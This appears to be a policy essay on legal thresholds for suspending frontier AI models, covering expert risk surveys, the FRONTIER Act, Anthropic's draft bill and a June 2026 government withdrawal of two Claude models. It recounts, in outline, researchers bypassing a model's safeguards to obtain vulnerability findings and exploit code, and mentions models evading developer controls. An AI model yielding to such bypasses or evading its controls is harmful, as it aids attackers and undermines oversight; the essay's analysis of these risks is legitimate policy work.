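| Negligible | at most minor injuries | at most brief, local disruption | at most noticeable bias |
| Minor | more serious injuries, no deaths | local disruption, such as a city-wide power cut | clear to systemic discrimination |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | regional disruption or failure of critical services | widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | regional to national collapse | systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions |
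| Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | continental to global collapse | systemic oppression worldwide |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on average if no new protections were added. With new protections, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). All 24 remained at 5% or more. The experts did not choose a common set of protections, so they may have had quite different policies in mind.

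A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly 230 times HSE's limit. The disaster could also be far larger than the kind that limit covers. The study's co-author Neil Thompson says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that people would not tolerate even a 10% risk in nuclear power or aviation.

That comparison mixes two kinds of number. To support its claim that a 10% chance is intolerable, the paper cites two documents on US dam safety, a field in which engineers assess one structure at a time. The AI figures are averages of what people believe about a whole technology, and the researchers warn that they are not measured frequencies. MIT Sloan also notes that the risk categories overlap and the figures should not be combined, so it would be wrong to treat 18 risks with a 10% chance each as independent and conclude that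 the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is 85%.

The survey's design also makes it poorly suited to measuring small risks. An expert using whole points could not choose a probability between zero and 1%, and 1% over five years is already about ten times HSE's limit. Averages can also hide disagreement. If 18 out of 20 experts gave catastrophe no points and the other two gave it 50 each, the average would be 5%.

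According to MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey with the University of Queensland, experts were to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of its effect on privacy or democracy, even if nobody died. The full scale lists "multiple countries without power" as one example of an infrastructure catastrophe, with no minimum duration. Read literally, that would include the Iberian blackout, which was almost over by the next morning.

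HSE's limit comes to about 0.1% over five years, which is within the forecasting tournaments' range of 0.01% to 0.35%. But the tournaments' forecasts are for far larger catastrophes, for which the limit would presumably be much stricter. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident killing a million people would be 1 in 100 million a year, and even the lowest of these forecasts would exceed it. The estimates are good evidence that many informed people consider the danger serious, which is enough to justify testing and cheap safeguards. But they are too imprecise to show whether a particular model's risk is below a numerical limit.

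The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Discrimination ranked below these, with an estimated 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if new protections were in place. The category was much broader than biased hiring software, for which that estimate would seem high. One expert cited the persecution of Uyghurs and the use of AI in military targeting, as well as recruitment and loans. Another expected substantial or severe harm from discrimination but gave catastrophe a zero probability.

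On the scale for unequal treatment, the hiring case would probably be "minor" or "substantial". But if biased software cost applicants $200 million a year, the financial loss alone could make it "severe", because that level starts at $100 million. An attack that left several cities without power would also be "severe".

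## What must be shown before a government may stop an AI system

Even a regulator who is convinced that an AI model is too dangerous can stop it only if the law allows. A legal threshold for acting has at least six parts:

- how large the possible harm has to be;
- how likely it has to be;
- how soon it has to be coming;
- how good the evidence has to be;
- who has to produce that evidence;
- how long the restriction can last.

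The risk threshold, the standard of proof and the duration of an order affect one another. The power to act against a 1% risk is of little use to officials who must first prove the 1% beyond reasonable doubt, and a mistaken order does less damage if it expires within a week.

In 2026 American lawmakers had two detailed proposals for blocking a frontier model. One was the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. The AI company Anthropic wrote the other and shared it with a few congressional offices, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Both use California's casualty and dollar thresholds, and they differ mainly over who decides and when.

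| Part | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | the same figures |
| Probability | a "foreseeable and material" risk | a foreseeable risk |
| Timing | "present or impending" | imminent |
| Who decides | the Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
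| Evidence | a preliminary determination, then a written finding | the court judges every question afresh |
| Burden of proof | on the Secretary, at a hearing | on the Commerce Department |
| Duration | up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | no fixed term reported |

### FRONTIER's emergency orders

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, its release, or the developer's own use of it. The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it.

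The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If the developer requested a hearing on the first day, the provisional order would lapse by day 37 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. No provisional order could last longer than 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

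No court could review the evidence for a provisional order until there was a final one, although a developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without defending the evidence to a judge. Stopping the model again would require materially different facts. A court could overturn a final order if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under that standard, judges usually ask whether officials reasoned sensibly from the evidence, not whether they themselves would have reached the same conclusion.

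An order can also be narrow. The Secretary could restrict only certain users or uses, or allow a model to run as long as the developer had particular safeguards. An order meant to prevent cyberattacks, for example, might block security work but leave the model available for translating documents.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

FRONTIER's second, slower test would require the largest developers to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. A verifier that concluded a catastrophic risk was imminent would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

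This test sets no maximum probability. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to society and has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. Another model has a 1% chance of causing the same loss, an expected loss of $10 billion, but is worth $1 billion, so it fails. By contrast, a risk above the British limit for industrial accidents counts as intolerable even if the plant is very profitable.

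The test also compares releasing a model with not releasing it, and leaves out the option of releasing it later. In the earlier option-value example, a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous was worth $4 million if the company deployed it immediately and $9 million if a year of testing came first. A verifier could approve immediate release because its benefits outweigh its risk, even though waiting was worth more.

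The Secretary does not have to apply this balance before issuing an emergency order. A very useful model could pass the verifier's assessment and still face suspension if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a danger to be imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, as FRONTIER's verifiers would. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, to issue an order (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, 2026).

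*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) mainly criticizes Anthropic's draft bill for making it very difficult to block a dangerous model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department seeking the order or to the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

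Because of that omission, the list covers the losses on only one side, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prove each of them in detail. The omission might still matter less than it appears to, because a judge who found a risk of mass death could hardly ignore it.

Critics also doubted that the department would get good evidence. Evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer cheap, undemanding audits. Developers would still choose their verifiers under FRONTIER, so this pressure would remain, but a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Hashim adds that Anthropic's draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models because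 of catastrophic risk, which could leave fewer ways to stop a model than exist today.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft bill. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

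Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He thinks the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that US workplace law already allows something similar, because officials can ask a court for a temporary order without telling the employer. Such an order can last at most five days.

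Both proposals involve a court, so the practical difference is whether the model keeps running during the dispute. If a judge needed two weeks to decide, a dangerous model could stay available for that time under Anthropic's draft, while a safe one could stay switched off for even longer under FRONTIER.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Cimino promised clearer limits on how far the bill would override state law, and said it was probably time to revisit the casualty and dollar thresholds. He offered to discuss the court's role further but proposed no specific change.

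Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new public appeal for federal rules around the start of December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it met a "chilly reception" outside the company. A few days later he wrote a post about the leaked draft, which appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). Amodei admitted that the draft overrode too much state law and that he had not read it before it leaked. He said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and he supported mandatory testing, the same access for evaluators as for employees, and limits on releases for safety reasons. He was not sure the company would write new legislative text.

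He still supported judicial review. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models often isn't forced to be rigorous and may approve too much, while one that must justify itself to a judge tends to be stricter. This is a reasonable argument for requiring an agency to give reasons, but it doesn't show that a judge must rule before the model goes offline, because FRONTIER's Secretary would also have to defend a final order in court.

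### How sure the government has to be

Proving a risk is different from proving a harm. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a model would give attackers a 5% chance of taking over a power grid, and a 60% chance that it would not help them at all. The overall chance of a takeover is 2% (40% × 5%). If a takeover would cost $20 billion, the expected loss is $400 million.

A court using the ordinary civil standard would ask whether the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Since 40% is less than half, the court would refuse an order without taking the $400 million into account. That standard works well when wrongly granting an order and wrongly refusing one would do about the same harm, but badly when one mistake would do far more harm than the other.

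The length of a suspension order matters as much as the evidence for it. Suppose suspending the model costs its developer and users $50 million a day, and the developer can remove the danger during the suspension. On the evidence above, the expected loss from leaving the model running is $400 million, so the suspension is worthwhile only if it lasts less than eight days. If tests in the first few days raised the chance that the model was dangerous from 40% to 80%, the expected loss would rise to $800 million, which would justify up to 16 more days.

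This supports FRONTIER's general design, which allows shorter orders on weaker evidence. But in this example a 45-day order would cost $2.25 billion, more than twice the expected loss even if the model were certainly dangerous. A Secretary acting on a preliminary determination would often need to make the first order much shorter than the 45 days the bill allows, or narrower so that it cost less per day.

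Neither proposal requires a developer to prove to the government that a model is safe before releasing it, as aircraft manufacturers must do for their aircraft. One argument for requiring this is that the developer knows most about its own model. Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator picked by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help anyone cause a catastrophe, so a strict burden on developers could amount to a ban. Requiring developers to hand over test results, and the government to justify any order, would correct much of the imbalance in information without risking a ban.

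### When waiting for imminence is too late

A danger can become impossible to stop long before it is imminent. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, and tests suggest that the model could help attackers take over a power grid. The attackers might need a year to prepare, so on Thursday the attack isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. But Thursday is the last day on which an order could keep the weights from them, because thousands of people will have copies by the time the attack is a week away.

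The same problem arises with any precaution that takes time. If utilities needed 180 days to fix the flaws that a new model could exploit, and "imminent" meant within 30 days, officials would get the power to delay the model, but 150 days too late.

FRONTIER's wording may avoid this. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the *risk* has to be present, not the catastrophe. Tests could show on Thursday that the risk already exists. But a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of a large enough loss. On a literal reading, almost any model with a catastrophic risk today also has an imminent one, so the word "imminent" adds hardly anything. A court might be reluctant to accept that reading, because Congress would presumably have a reason for including the word.

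Older American laws have dealt with the same difficulty. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about hazardous waste, the Supreme Court accepted that for a danger to be imminent, the threat must exist now, though its effects may come later. Workplace safety law treats a danger as imminent if it could cause death or serious harm at once, or before the agency's ordinary procedures could remove it. The workplace definition would suit AI well because it depends on how long a remedy takes. No ordinary procedure can recall published weights, so a plan to publish dangerous ones could count as an imminent danger even if an attack was a year away.

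The main argument for keeping a strict rule is that officials could abuse a looser one. Any frontier model might eventually contribute to a catastrophe, so a Secretary who did not have to show that the danger was close could find grounds to suspend almost any model, including one made by a political opponent.

In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled in August that the designation was retaliation for public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The digital-rights group EFF argues that the administration has repeatedly singled out Anthropic for arbitrary sanctions while reducing AI regulation in general.

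Requiring harm to be imminent is only one protection against abuse, and it fails in the cases where a mistake would be permanent. FRONTIER has other protections, including published reasons, expiry dates and notice to Congress within three days. Lawmakers could keep the imminence rule and add an exception for developers about to do something irreversible. A judge can much more easily check whether a company plans to publish a model's weights on Friday than whether the model will be dangerous in ten years. The Secretary would still need evidence that the model could cause a catastrophe, and the exception would not cover the many models that companies keep on their own servers.

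### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government took two of the most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market without using either proposal. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

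On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order covered the company's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team had told the White House about this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass that consisted mainly of asking the model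 to read some code and fix the flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company later tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from getting this particular help, because they could have used another model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government may have known things it did not publish. Officials could also reasonably have worried that the bypass might not be the only one. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using those abilities. But Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

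The stated legal reason was different again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Gizmodo notes that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to control chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

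Lawyers and legislators questioned whether the law allowed it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company exports anything when it lets people use a model. Members of Congress asked in a letter what facts supported a finding about military intelligence and whether the department had followed the required interagency process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

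The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time offline at 18 days. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). His statement doesn't make clear what a company would have to do to avoid a similar order.

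### What the government could undo

The government could reverse the withdrawal because Anthropic still had the models on its own servers, and restoring access took a day. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, an order three days later would have achieved much less. Orders under FRONTIER would have the same limit, because they would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts together with it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. The power to suspend a model is therefore most useful when its release can also be partly reversed.

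There is good reason to accept weaker evidence for a short suspension, because a mistaken one ends in weeks, whereas publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. But the June order had drawbacks, and some of its effects outlasted it.

Customers lost 18 days of use. At the hypothetical $50 million a day used earlier, that would have cost $900 million. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in important systems also lost access, so the precaution may have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. After the models returned, the new filter wrongly flagged more harmless coding requests. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also found basic biology questions blocked.

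The damage to trust may last longest. The article argues that other countries now have more reason to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers, and Mowshowitz thinks the order permanently harmed relations with US allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presents the episode as part of a wider shift towards ad hoc government control. If foreign customers turn to models whose weights anyone can download, a later US order will have less effect on those customers.

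Under FRONTIER, the Secretary would normally have had to warn Anthropic and let it fix the problem before issuing an order. The Secretary would have stated in the order what the company had to do to end it, and would have had 14 days to answer a request to lift it. But a single provisional order could have covered the whole 18 days, so the company might never have had a court ruling on the evidence.

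A careful procedure for emergency orders protects developers only if officials can't easily choose a less careful one, and FRONTIER might not have stopped the government from using export controls instead. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter gave military intelligence as the reason, so a court would have had to decide whether that was a separate ground. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls either.

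### Fixing the trigger in advance

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when a danger appears, or it may be too late to reduce it. The dilemma is worse for AI than for many technologies because a model's abilities can improve faster than researchers can study them.

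One response is to decide in advance what evidence will be enough. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further protection, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree to such a promise, because someone who thinks models will never be able to take over a grid, for example, should expect that a promise about that ability will never require safeguards or a delay.

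Any trigger must still balance false alarms against missed dangers. Suppose testers give a model 20 chances to take control of a copy of a power grid's control system. They want to stop a model whose true success rate is 20% but allow one whose true rate is 5%.

| Stop the model if it succeeds at least | Chance of stopping the 20% model | Chance of stopping the 5% model |
|---|---|---|
| once | 99% | 64% |
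| three times | 79% | 8% |

With a trigger of one success, testers would almost never miss the more dangerous model but would usually stop the less dangerous one too. With a trigger of three successes, they would miss the more dangerous model about a fifth of the time. More tests would reduce both errors. If the harm from a missed danger would be irreversible and a delay would last only a few weeks, the lower trigger makes more sense.

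After the June withdrawal, Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, began drafting a shared scale for the severity of a bypass. It would rate how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first of these, since weaker models gave the same help.

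A scale like this would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June. But Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a bypass that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic commits to start deploying protections immediately in that case, which is sensible but responds to harm rather than preventing it. To prevent irreversible harm, governments have to act on an ability shown earlier, such as a successful attack on a copy of the grid.

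A company that sets voluntary triggers can also rewrite them when a competitor gets ahead, and it usually runs the tests itself. FRONTIER would require large developers to publish their thresholds, follow their own frameworks and pay for an annual audit, but they would choose most of the thresholds themselves, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. Those requirements would be a natural place to set common triggers, and officials could update them every year without asking Congress.

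### Applying the threshold to the two cases

The hiring case would meet most of the six conditions more easily than the grid case, although neither emergency power covers it.

| Part | Hiring case | Grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Size | too small, and discrimination isn't a listed cause | probably large enough |
| Probability | the rejections are already happening | very uncertain |
| Timing | present | possibly not imminent until it is too late |
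| Evidence | application records, if employers keep them | mainly tests on copies of control systems |
| Who has to prove it | rejected applicants or an enforcement agency | the Commerce Department |
| Cost of a restriction | employers return to other ways of screening | millions of people may lose a useful model |

Suppose an audit shows that a vendor's hiring software rejects qualified women far more often than equally qualified men. The harm is already occurring, so no forecast is needed, and employers could suspend the software right away at modest cost. If the test ignored the size and cause of the harm, the case for an immediate order would be stronger against this software than against a frontier model that might help attackers next year. However, getting the records and showing that the disparity is unjustified may take years.

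Governments can already stop systems like this under other laws. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency said that the system had produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The ban is about 20 times as long as a final order under FRONTIER, but it came long after the harm, since Rite Aid had used the technology from 2012 to 2020. In the European Union, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, national authorities will be able to make a vendor correct or withdraw hiring software that breaks them, without having to show that anyone might die.

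In the grid case, the result depends on when the government acts. Before release, a developer's tests might show that its model can take over a copy of a control system. The Secretary could then restrict the model under FRONTIER if the loss would be large enough, the attack had a listed cause, and a court accepted that a present risk was enough even if no attack was imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge of the danger before the release date, and the developer would be in court to explain the consequences of a delay.

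If the company keeps the model on its own servers, officials can still act after release. They could block the functions that attackers need, watch for attempts, and widen or lift the order as they learn more. Once an attack had started, it would be easy to show that the threat was imminent, but AI agents might work fast enough to finish the attack before a judge had read the petition. If the weights were already public, even an immediate order would not stop the attackers' copies, and the grid's operators would have to rely on their own defences.
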